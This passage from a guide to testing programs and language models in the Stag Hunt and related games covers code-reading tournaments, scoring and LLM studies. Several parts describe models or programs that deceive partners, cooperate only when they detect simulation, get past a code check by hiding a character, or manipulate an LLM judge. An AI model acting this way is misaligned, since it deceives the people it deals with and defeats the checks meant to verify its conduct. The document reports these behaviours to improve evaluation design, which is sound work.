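- Some opponents may be exact copies. A program can't tell whether it is the original, and its author receives only the original's winnings.
- There are enough prizes for everyone, so nobody needs to make another program lose. There are also enough games for most of the luck to even out, so each author should aim for the highest average payoff.

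A tester should also give the program the payoffs as a table. If the program has to deduce them from the game's code, someone can write that code to trigger the problem described earlier, in which the program proves something misleading about a move it then never makes. A table reduces this risk, but Orthonormal notes that the naive program might still find a misleading proof and defect against itself.

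### The fairness condition

An opponent can spoil a test by reacting to what a program is instead of what it does. Yudkowsky imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for agents that use a certain decision theory, Q, and puts a million dollars in it for everyone else. All agents should take both boxes, because their choice has no connection with the contents. The Q-agents end up poorer, but this is not evidence against Q.

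Yudkowsky calls a problem fair, or decision-determined, if all agents that make the same decision face the same payoffs, whichever algorithm led them to it. Other players may respond to a prediction of the agent's decision, but not to anything else about the agent. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem breaks this rule because its predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

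Past results can't establish that a problem is fair. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The length of illness seems to depend only on the vaccine, but B might make people with a different genotype ill for only a day, and perhaps none of them has ever taken it. A tester therefore has to check how the opponents work as well as what they have done.

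CliqueBot fails the fairness condition, since an extra space in its partner's code is enough to change its move. FairBot comes much closer, because it responds to what it can prove about its partner's move. It still isn't perfectly fair, since if its partner hunts stag but FairBot can't prove it, FairBot responds as if the partner hunted hare. A tester can look for unfair opponents by rewriting the tested program's code without changing its moves, then checking whether any opponent changes its reply.

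Some causal decision theorists would want a stricter rule that lets other players respond only to actions the agent has already taken. That would exclude every opponent that reads code to predict a move. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver does better by picking up passengers who will pay and has no grudge against any way of thinking. People guess at each other's future behaviour, so a theory of choice has to account for that. This seems a sound defence of using predictors in tests. A tester can still report results against constant opponents separately, since both sides should accept those.

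### Does reading code change the game?

A reader of *Decision Theories* objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing a different game that only resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, because how a player decides should not be part of the game. On this view, the well-posed game is between the programmers. Each estimates which programs are likely to be entered and submits the one that would do best against them on average.

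The objector also argued that no decision theory can be the correct one for such tournaments. For any theory D, someone can fill the pool with programs that defect against D and cooperate with everyone else. The same is possible in the main Stag Hunt (4/0/3/3). If every opponent hunts hare with FairBot and stag with all other programs, FairBot gets 3 in each match and constant Stag gets 4.

The reply in the discussion accepted that access to code changes the game, just as repetition does. But it pointed out that some real conflicts are closer to the version with access to code, such as a cold war in which each side has spies in the other's government. It also said that a program trying to maximise its own payoff wouldn't punish a decision theory just for the sake of punishing it. The Stag Hunt example supports this, because each punisher gets 3 from its match with FairBot when it could have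 got 4.

The reply justifies the tests, but not the idea that one program is best against all opponents. We can't predict which program will score highest without assuming something about its opponents, so a tester should publish the pool of opponents along with the scores. Running the same programs with and without access to their opponents' code would show how much of the result comes from reading it.

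### A grid of results

Three opponents are enough to distinguish many of the programs from the earlier sections. The table shows each program's move and points in the main Stag Hunt, assuming unlimited search for the programs that look for proofs.

| Program | Against constant Stag | Against constant Hare | Against an exact copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant Stag** | Stag, 4 | Stag, 0 | Stag, 4 | 8 |
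| **Constant Hare** | Hare, 3 | Hare, 3 | Hare, 3 | 9 |
| **CliqueBot** | Hare, 3 | Hare, 3 | Stag, 4 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | Hare, 3 | Hare, 3 | Stag, 4 | 10 |
| **FairBot** | Stag, 4 | Hare, 3 | Stag, 4 | 11 |
| **Best-responder, looks for Stag first** | Stag, 4 | Hare, 3 | Stag, 4 | 11 |
| **Best-responder, looks for Hare first** | Stag, 4 | Hare, 3 | Hare, 3 | 10 |

A best-responder whose searches all fail plays its default move, so a version with a limited search could give either result against a copy.

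FairBot and the best-responder that looks for Stag first are indistinguishable here. Matching the partner is the best reply in a Stag Hunt, so a program that only reciprocates and a program that only maximises its own points do the same thing. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the 2011 payoffs separates them:

| Program | Against constant Cooperate | Against constant Defect | Against an exact copy | Total |
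|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Cooperate, 4 | Defect, 1 | Cooperate, 4 | 9 |
| **Best-responder** | Defect, 7 | Defect, 1 | Defect, 1 | 9 |
| **PrudentBot** | Defect, 7 | Defect, 1 | Cooperate, 4 | 12 |

FairBot and the best-responder make different moves against two of the three opponents but earn equal totals, so a tester who recorded only the totals would miss the difference. The tie also depends on the mix of opponents. Each extra constant cooperator in the pool raises the best-responder's total by 3 points relative to FairBot's, and each extra copy lowers it by 3.

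PrudentBot shows why one game is not enough to test an agent. Its rule earns it 3 points more than FairBot against constant Cooperate but loses it 1 point against constant Stag. A tester who saw only the Stag Hunt might conclude that PrudentBot failed to predict that its partner would hunt stag, although it can easily prove this.

CliqueBot makes the same moves as PrudentBot in both games. To distinguish them, the tester can add a copy of each program with one variable renamed. PrudentBot should still hunt stag with its altered copy, while CliqueBot will hunt hare.

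None of these programs plays Stag against constant Hare and Hare against constant Stag. Both moves lose points, so a program that makes them probably has the labels swapped.

### Two tournaments in which programs read code

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports a 2013 contest on LessWrong with 21 entries. Each program played every other program once, for a single round, and could read its opponent's code. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, ahead of two others with 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

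This looks like a defeat for code-reading, but it was partly luck. A commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | Place in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn's** | 33 | 37.1 | 1 |
| **selbram's** | 34 | 36.2 | 2 |
| **Margaret Sy's** | 39 | 35.0 | 3 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT's** | 36 | 32.5 | 6 |
| **rpglover64's** | 38 | 32.0 | 7 |

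The new leaders did read code, but they hardly cooperated. In the original run, Quinn's program cooperated only with the three entries that always cooperated, and selbram's defected against everyone. Selbram had designed the program to copy its opponent's move and to defect against opponents that didn't simulate it properly, expecting many more programs to do so. Almost none did, so a conditional cooperator looked like a constant defector.

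Another commenter thought the people who worked hardest had made a similar mistake by planning for clever opponents and neglecting the simple ones, which were common. Some entries also broke the fairness condition. For example, the program that finished last cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine", the term for a program that prints its own code.

Recognising allies mattered even more in the Darwin Game, a LessWrong tournament from 2020. On each turn, two programs each named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. Each pair played 100 turns, and a program's points determined its share of the population in the next round. The 54 programs included 21 simple ones written by the organiser, such as one that always named 3.

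Ten entrants agreed to build their programs on a shared template. These programs would recognise each other from their code and cooperate until round 90, after which each could use any strategy. Two identical programs can't divide 5 points, because one has to name 2 and the other 3. The template decided which program named which number by comparing the code each entrant had added.

Eight of the ten kept the agreement, and one submitted nothing. The remaining entrant noticed that the template and Python had different rules for whether an obscure character starts a new line, and hid that character in a comment to get a different program past the check. Another contestant's code tried to rewrite any opponent that simulated it, so that the opponent would always name 0. The organiser later marked the first published results as wrong, so they can't be used to judge which approach worked best. The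 entries still show that passing a check on the code is weak evidence of how a program will behave when its author has a reason to cheat.

### Scoring by rank

Orthonormal's rules tell authors to maximise their own payoff. Most real tournaments name a winner instead, which changes the incentives. Suppose that the tester scores the main Stag Hunt by how many points a player finishes ahead of its partner:

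| Lead over the partner | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 0 | −3 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 0 |

Hare is now better whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a reason to hunt stag. Constant Hare can never lose a match scored this way, even though it never earns more than 3 points.

The distortion is smaller in a large tournament scored by total points. If a program hunts hare with constant Stag instead of joining it, it loses 1 point and its partner loses 4. With *N* programs, its lead over the average rival changes by

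4/(*N* − 1) − 1,

which is positive only when there are fewer than five programs. Near the top of the table the problem returns, because a program competing with one close rival gains by giving up 1 point to take away 4.

In a 2014 successor to the 2013 contest, programs played 100-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could simulate their opponents. In each round, both programs scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The organiser eliminated low scorers in stages, and the program with the second-highest average in the first stage usually failed to reach the final. One match between two strong entries ended 104 to 99, although cooperating in every round would have given each program 300.

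Everyone knew that the 100th round was the last, so programs had an incentive to defect near the end. One participant described a rule that removes this incentive. A program using it plays like Trigger from the opening section, but in round 98 it also simulates what its opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100. If the simulation shows a defection, the program starts defecting at once. An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each of the remaining rounds, so its best reply is to cooperate throughout. The rule maximises points against a copy of itself, but it doesn't guarantee a win in a tournament where rivals will give up points to lower each other's scores.

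The effect of rank is clearest in a hunting contest from 2013, described in *EdTech startup hosts AI Hunger Games*. Each program started with a stock of food. In every round it chose to hunt or slack with each of the others:

| | Hunt | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Slack** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Despite its name, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Slacking gains a program 1 unit of food and takes 3 from its partner, whatever the partner does. Programs saw only each opponent's reputation, the fraction of times it had hunted, so they couldn't tell which opponents had slacked against them. Programs that ran out of food dropped out, and the one with the most food at the end won.

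A group bonus made the game somewhat like a stag hunt again. If the total number of hunts in a round reached a random target, every program received 2 units for each of its partners, or 40 units in a game with 21 programs. If reputation doesn't matter, a program that maximises its own food should hunt whenever its choice has more than a 1 in 40 chance of deciding the bonus. A program that only has to finish ahead of its rivals should slack, because they lose the bonus too. One participant noticed that the leading programs might even benefit from preventing the bonus, since it kept weaker programs alive.

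Scoring by population share, as in the Darwin Game, has a different side effect. It makes growth depend on the ratio between scores. One participant calculated that a program with a tenth of the population that scored 200 points while the rest scored 250 would lose about 18% of its share in one round and, at that rate, half of it in three or four rounds. Adding 100 to every payoff in the main Stag Hunt leaves the threshold p* at 0.75 but reduces a growth advantage from 4:3 to 104:103. A tester who uses this method should therefore state where zero lies on the payoff scale.

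### Are a few famous games a fair sample?

The Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are only three of the games with two players and two moves. Simpson argues that researchers pay far too much attention to these three. Counts of the full set range from 78 to 6,561, largely because people disagree about when two payoff tables represent the same game. The count of 78 excludes games in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes. A count of 144 treats many games as different when the players swap roles, and the count of 6,561 treats every arrangement of the table as a different game. Simpson includes games with indifference, treats rearranged tables as the same game, and counts 726.

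He then asks how often each game would come up if payoffs were random. The group that contains most of the famous games accounts for at most 8%. A short calculation confirms this. If neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, each can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, giving 24 × 24 = 576 equally likely tables. The group's 12 symmetric games account for 4 tables each, or 48 of the 576 (8.3%). Symmetric Stag Hunts make up about 2% of the tables, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken 0.7% each. The main Stag Hunt isn't among the 576 tables, because its hare hunters are indifferent to what their partner does.

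Simpson accepts that symmetric games may be more common in life than in his calculation, perhaps because of human psychology or some structure in the environment, but he thinks people who study these games have to show that they are.

The criticism is sound when applied to general claims. A program that hunts stag in 90% of Stag Hunts will not necessarily cooperate in 90% of the situations it meets. But random payoffs are not a sample of those situations either, because people often choose whom they deal with and on what terms.

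The criticism applies less to using the games as probes. Three quarters of the 576 tables have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Only one table in eight has two such equilibria, and in half of those tables both players prefer the same one. Only about 6% of the games in a random sample would therefore pose the problem of the Stag Hunt.

Still, a tester can learn from Simpson by adding asymmetric games. In a symmetric game, a program can do well against copies of itself by comparing only the outcomes in which both players make the same move. To check whether it does more than that, the tester can set the payoff for a hare at 3 for one hunter and 1 for the other. Their thresholds are then 0.75 and 0.25, and a program in either role has to account for the difference between its partner's position and its own.

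Simpson's example of a neglected game would also suit a test of commitment. A boy and a girl are choosing clothes for a date:

| | Girl wears red dress | Girl wears jeans |
|---|---|---|
| **Boy wears suit** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Boy wears jeans** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

The girl's payoff depends only on what the boy wears. She can threaten to wear jeans unless he wears a suit, and carrying out the threat does not lower her payoff. In Chicken, a leader that threatens to defect loses 7 points if it has to carry out the threat. A program that makes threats in the first game but not in Chicken may be responding to that loss.

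### Checking for false readings

Before drawing conclusions about how a program reasons, a tester should rule out some simpler explanations:

- A higher score may be luck. Three of the 2013 entries were identical constant cooperators, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. Their averages over the 100 reruns were within 0.1 points of each other. In the main Stag Hunt, constant Stag gets 0 or 4 from a partner that tosses a coin, so its average over 100 matches will typically be off by about 0.2 points. If the tester can read the probabilities from the code, it is better to calculate the expected score.
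- Cooperation between copies may depend on a password. One 2013 contestant, whose program tried to recognise itself, invited future entrants to put the word "LightninRoy" in their code. The tester can paste any suspected password into a constant hare hunter and see whether the program hunts stag with it.
- A hostile move may come from a timer. Several 2013 programs stopped simulating slow opponents and defected against them. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The tester should record timeouts separately and repeat those matches with a longer limit.
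- A cooperative move may depend on being in a simulation. One 2014 entrant tried to make a program that would cooperate if it detected that its opponent was simulating it, and would otherwise defect in the last round. Comparing its simulated moves with its real ones would expose this.
- A win may reflect the scoring rule. The tester should compare each total with the most that any program could have earned from the same opponents. In the Stag Hunt grid, that is 4 from constant Stag, 3 from constant Hare and 4 from a copy.

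## Running the games on learning agents and language models

Several checks in the previous section depend on reading a program's code, which helps little when an agent has learned its rule. The tester has to infer the rule from many plays, and small samples leave it uncertain. If an agent hunts stag in 70 of 100 identical games, its true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%.

### Imitation on a grid

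The simplest learners copy whoever is doing well. Skyrms and the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander have both studied such learners in models where agents sit on a grid and play only with their neighbors.

Suppose each agent plays the main Stag Hunt (4/0/3/3) with its eight neighbours, then copies the move of the highest scorer among itself and those neighbours. A hare hunter always scores 24. A stag hunter scores 4 for each neighbour who also hunts stag, so it needs seven such neighbours to beat a hare hunter.

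If a three-by-three block of stag hunters is placed in a grid of hare hunters, the stag hunter in the centre scores 32. The other eight can all see it, so they keep hunting stag. The only stag hunters the hare hunters can see are those outer eight, who score 12 or 20, so the hare hunters keep hunting hare and the block stays the same size.

If agents can look two squares away when they choose whom to copy, the hare hunters next to the block see the centre's total payoff of 32 and switch to stag. The block then grows by one ring each round until it fills the grid. If agents play the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, the block disappears in two rounds, because everyone except the centre has too few stag-hunting neighbours. Raising the payoff for a shared stag to 10, as in the big-stag table, makes the block spread under all three rules.

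| Rule | Main table | Big-stag table |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best of the eight neighbours | Survives without growing | Spreads |
| Copy the best within two squares | Spreads | Spreads |
| Best reply to the neighbours' last moves | Disappears | Spreads |

The starting share matters because it determines whether such a block exists. On a grid of 100 by 100 agents, if each has a 50% chance of starting with Stag, about 20 stag hunters will have only stag hunters as neighbours. Stag then takes over if agents copy others up to two squares away. If only 10% start with Stag, almost certainly no stag hunter will outscore its neighbours, and everyone will hunt hare after one round. If every agent meets every other agent, Stag needs a starting share above 75% to take over.

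A tester can tell which of the three rules the agents follow by placing a single block and watching its edge, but not from the final share of Stag alone.

### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learner shifts towards moves that have earned it more. Two such learners that start by moving at random in the main table tend to settle on Hare, because it is the better reply to a partner who moves at random.

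Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) found in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that rewarding even one agent for its partner's payoff as well as its own could raise the chance that the group learned to cooperate. Suppose, using the payoffs in the main table, that one learner's reward gives weight *w* to its partner's points and 1 − *w* to its own. Against a random partner, Stag then earns 2 + 1.5*w* on average and Hare earns 3 − 1.5*w*, so Stag is the better move once *w* exceeds one third. As this learner hunts stag more often, Stag also becomes the better move for its selfish partner, provided the partner hasn't already settled on Hare.

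An agent's choice of Hare is harder to interpret when hunting takes skill. In a gridworld, a simulated map divided into squares, two agents may have to walk to the stag and arrive together. Suppose the partner always intends to hunt stag but gets each step right only 95% of the time. It completes a five-step hunt 77% of the time and a six-step hunt 74% of the time. With the main payoffs, the five-step hunt is worth joining but the six-step hunt is not. Agents in a larger world can therefore settle on Hare even if they are just as confident that their partners intend to hunt stag. To tell whether an agent chooses Hare because it doubts its partner's skill or its partner's intentions, a tester can pair it with a scripted partner that always reaches the stag on time.

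A more recent experiment also found that coordination was harder in a gridworld than in a game defined by a payoff table. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had OpenAI's o4-mini model write code for one player after reading the other player's code, and revise it in response to the results. None of their games was called a Stag Hunt, but the Climbing Game was similar. Both players get 11 if they coordinate on the best move, but a mismatch can lose them 30 each. The model found the best outcome almost immediately. In a gridworld where two agents had to collect food together, results varied widely and worsened in the later steps. The model's success in the Climbing Game is weak evidence about trust, because both players always received the same payoff and the model could read its partner's code.

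### Language models in the Stag Hunt

Early work on language models focused on their biases. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) examined how choices in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma changed with the order of the moves, the payoffs attached to each label, and the behaviour the prompt asked for. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4-Turbo tended to choose the move that could produce the greatest common gain, while Llama-3-8B tended to choose the one that could gain it the most individually.

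In the Stag Hunt, both of those rules select Stag, and so does the cruder rule of picking the row with the largest number in the table. Hunting the stag together always has the highest payoff, so no Stag Hunt table alone can reveal whether a model is using this cruder rule. A tester has to add information about the partner, such as the known pool described earlier, and see whether the model switches to Hare when it should.

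Average rates of Stag are also hard to interpret because they can depend heavily on the prompt. In *NetworkGames* (2025), models prompted with different personalities chose Stag 52.7% of the time overall, but personalities described as guided by feeling cooperated clearly more than those described as guided by thinking.

The largest recent survey is Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models on 38 games. Two of these were Stag Hunts, but the survey groups them with four other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wants to avoid matching. The models' coordination scores of 0.62 to 0.85 are therefore not rates of hunting stag. (The trial counts for the survey's two designs also add up to more than its stated total.)

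The survey is more useful for showing how to infer a rule from behaviour. In repeated games of cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated after either. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round 9 but never in round 10, the last, a drop that an overall cooperation rate would have hidden. The figures for the newest models in the survey are rough because those models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

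*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, with a Stag Hunt as a baseline. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble finding and playing the better equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag. This could be a failure of reasoning, but a model that doubted that its partner would hunt stag might have had good reason to hunt hare. In the single-round dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

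That seems to conflict with Affonso, who found cooperation rates of around 70% for Anthropic's larger models, including the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Tewolde and colleagues tested. But Tewolde and colleagues asked for a single move and told each model to maximise its own points, while most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds. Cooperating can raise a player's own score in a repeated game, so both results may be right.

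Stag Hunt tests can require very different amounts of trust. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses pairs, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses groups of four, and *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses groups of ten in which the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins. In all three, a player who hunts stag alone or in a failed hunt gets 0. The last column shows how likely each partner must be to hunt stag, independently of the others, before Stag is the better move in a single round.

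| Test | Players | Shared stag | Hare | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | 2 | 5 | 3 or 1 | 33% |
| *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | 4 | 10 | 3 | 67% |
| *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* | 10 | 20 | 12 | 94% |

A model that hunts stag in the first test and hare in the third may have the same confidence in its partners both times. The prompts also differ, since the two-player prompt gives the payoffs without naming the game, while the ten-player prompt includes the name "stag hunt" and the statement that everyone "earns far more" when the group coordinates on Stag, which comes close to recommending the move.

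### Announcements, mediators and contracts

In the two-player and four-player tests, the models can make non-binding announcements before they move. In the four-player game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to mislead them. In the two-player game, a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise, so it has a reason to mislead its partner, and Aumann's argument against trusting announcements applies.

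In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished planned deception from changes of mind by having each model write a private plan, make a public announcement and then move, in six repeated games. Models that broke their word had usually planned to do so. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of broken promises were planned. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. When the two kinds played together, a payoff gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A tester therefore shouldn't generalise about a model's honesty from one game, or about how well announcements work from games between copies of the same model.

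*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned the models their announcements to isolate the decision to break them. It argues that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it chose itself. This is doubtful, because a model may reasonably treat an assigned promise as less binding, and choosing an announcement can be part of deciding what to do, as Farrell suggested about people.

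Tewolde and colleagues tested arrangements that do bind. One was a mediator, a third party that follows a published plan and moves for any player who delegates to it. In the main Stag Hunt, a suitable plan would be to play Stag if both players delegate and Hare if only one does. A player who delegates then gets 4 or 3 and is never left hunting stag alone. Another was a contract, in which the players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a hare hunter had to pay 2 points to a partner it left hunting stag alone, the threshold p* in the main table would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

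Each model had to propose a mediator or contract. The models then voted and played under the winning proposal. The researchers also tried repeating the game with the same partner, and rotating partners while showing each player's record. They scaled the results from the four dilemmas so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
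| Partner's record | 0.32 |
| Partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Contracts did best in the dilemmas, but in the Stag Hunt they were the only arrangement that failed to solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. If so, a tester who offers a contract is partly testing whether the model can draft and understand one, and should also offer a simple commitment to Stag. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one combination.

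### Models that write and read strategies

A language model can also write a program that plays the game for it, so the tester again has code to read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a spatial coin-collecting game, but not in a Stag Hunt.

They first tested whether models could understand strategic code. Each model read one of 239 published strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a constant cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some weaker models lost more accuracy. GPT-4.1 Nano, asked to reason step by step, fell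 from 82.2% to 68.9%. Models also did worse on strategies that used randomness.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read their opponents' code. Each copy had one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, do so without deception, or deceive where that helped. After each ten-round game, each copy could see its opponent's program and write a new one for itself. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and all three types generally scored highest against the agents told not to deceive.

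The programs used their opponents' code most in the first game. After that, the models mainly adapted between games, using what they had seen. Their programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, often variants of tit-for-tat, and more complex in the coin game. A tester who wants to know whether reading code helps should therefore record whether the submitted programs read their opponents' code.

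Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome, much as in a Stag Hunt.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced code with ordinary prose. Each entrant is a short document saying how it would treat others. One strategy, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or takes them all, after a language model has read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy requires. Every pair meets twice, once in each role. Because extra units are worth less and less, the totals for the two meetings are:

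| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Take** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a Stag Hunt. Of the nine strategies, Mirror, which shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it, scored highest with 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. A strategy that also took from unconditional sharers came a close second. The third-placed strategy punished any strategy that would take from unconditional sharers, so it and the second-placed strategy took from each other, even though both were conditional cooperators.

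When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking would fit their rule. Löb's theorem settles this question for two FairBots, but here the outcome depends on the language model that reads the documents, and its ruling was that both share. Glass treats this as a feature of the arena, not of the strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the main tournament. Two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and none of the disagreements concerned the two Mirrors. The result is fairly robust to the choice of judge, but it shows how current models interpret a rule worded this way and doesn't prove that the rule leads to cooperation.

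A reader of *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an earlier call for entries, objected that the best entry might be a text that manipulates the judge. The organiser's answer was to review entries by hand and reject clear attempts at this. That should stop crude manipulation, but a tester could also give the judge a neutral paraphrase of each strategy and check that the judge's decisions stay the same.

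### When training changes how a model reasons about its copies

Training a model on these games can change more than its moves. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each of which set up a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Many prompts raised the lone defector's payoff to 10. Again, none of the games was a Stag Hunt.

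For each prompt, the training procedure sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. It then reinforced answers that beat the group average and discouraged those below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, the cooperators average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training favours defection. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, which is also the group average, so training does not reinforce their joint cooperation.

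The model learned to defect, and it also became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, while two changed the other way. After training, the model said in 18 of 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, compared with none of 20 before training.

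This is good evidence that training on games can affect a model's answers to abstract questions. We can infer little from it about how large the effect would be in ordinary training, because the experimenters designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, as they acknowledge.

The same procedure would work differently in the main Stag Hunt. If *k* of the 16 answers choose Stag, each Stag answer averages 4(*k* − 1)/15 and each Hare answer gets 3. Training therefore reinforces Stag if at least 13 answers choose it and Hare otherwise, which would amplify whichever habit the model started with. A model that hunts hare with its copies after such training may have learned this from the early mix of answers, so the tester shouldn't assume that it holds a theory of rational choice that recommends Hare.

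### Changing the prompt without changing the game

A language model's move can depend on details that shouldn't matter to a player who cares only about points. A tester can vary these one at a time:

- The labels. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with neutral pairs of letters such as J and F, chosen at random. The tester should also swap which letter means Stag.
- The order. Rearranging the table, as in the previous section, exposes a model that always picks the first option only if the tester reports the rate of Stag separately for each order. The average over random orders would be one half, which looks like indecision.
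- The story. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* presents the same payoffs in six settings, including business, team and international relations. A difference between stories isn't always a mistake, since a model may take a story about teammates as a reason to care about their points. Stating the goal in every version makes the comparison fairer.
- The scale. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models played differently when the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size. Mistral Large also defected more as the payoffs grew, while GPT-4o tended the other way.

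Two assignments of labels, two orders, six stories and two scales give 48 prompts for one payoff table. Playing each prompt 20 times takes 960 plays, or 8,640 for all nine tables in the series described earlier. Using fewer plays can produce false findings. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) tests whether adding a line such as "You are risk averse" shifts a model towards Hare. It subtracts the number of Stag choices from the number of Hare choices, divides by the total of 15, and treats a result above 0.2 or below -0.2 as a clear tendency. A model choosing at random, with equal odds, would show such a "clear tendency" about 30% of the time.

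### Do the tests measure recall?

The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may recognise the game and repeat the standard answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about strategy in the training data may have influenced the programs their models wrote.

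Changing the story doesn't prevent a language model from recognizing the game. One prompt in the Kimi experiment describes two stalls at a fair that can hold or cut their prices. It never names the game, but the model identifies it as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma in the first line of its reasoning. Replacing the action names with random letters is unlikely to prevent this either, because the model can still identify the game from the payoffs.

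But a model can recognise a game without reciting the standard answer to it. Before training, Kimi went on from that first line to write that defection was the standard answer, but that a copy would reason as it did, and it cooperated. After training it recognised the same game and defected. The code-reading results also count against pure recall, since o4-mini lost only about three percentage points when every name in the code was made meaningless. However, a model might still recognise a familiar strategy by its structure, and predicting what a program will do is a different skill from choosing a move.

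Unpublished payoff tables provide a more direct test, especially where the familiar answer is wrong. A tester can keep the deer and hare story but raise the payoff for a hare in the main table from 3 to 5. Hare is then better whatever the partner does, and a model that still hunts stag to reach the "efficient" outcome is ignoring the payoffs. If the hare payoff is returned to 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 3.5 instead of 0, Stag is always better, and a model that warns of the risk and hunts hare makes the opposite mistake.

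Payoff tables with less obvious numbers test whether the model can calculate. Suppose a shared stag is worth 53 points to each hunter, a lone stag hunter gets 11, and a hare hunter gets 37 beside a stag hunter and 29 beside another hare hunter. Hunting stag then has the higher expected score only if more than about 53% of the pool hunts stag. A model that maximises its expected points should therefore hunt hare if 45% of the pool hunts stag, and stag if 60% does. No textbook contains the answer, although a model could have learned the method from one. That is fine, because a tester usually wants to know whether the model can apply the method.

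### Comparing reasons with choices

Language models can explain their moves, which gives the tester more evidence, but an explanation may not match the move. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' reasoning and found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one move was better whatever the other players did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A tester who saw only the moves might have concluded that GPT-4o didn't understand the game.

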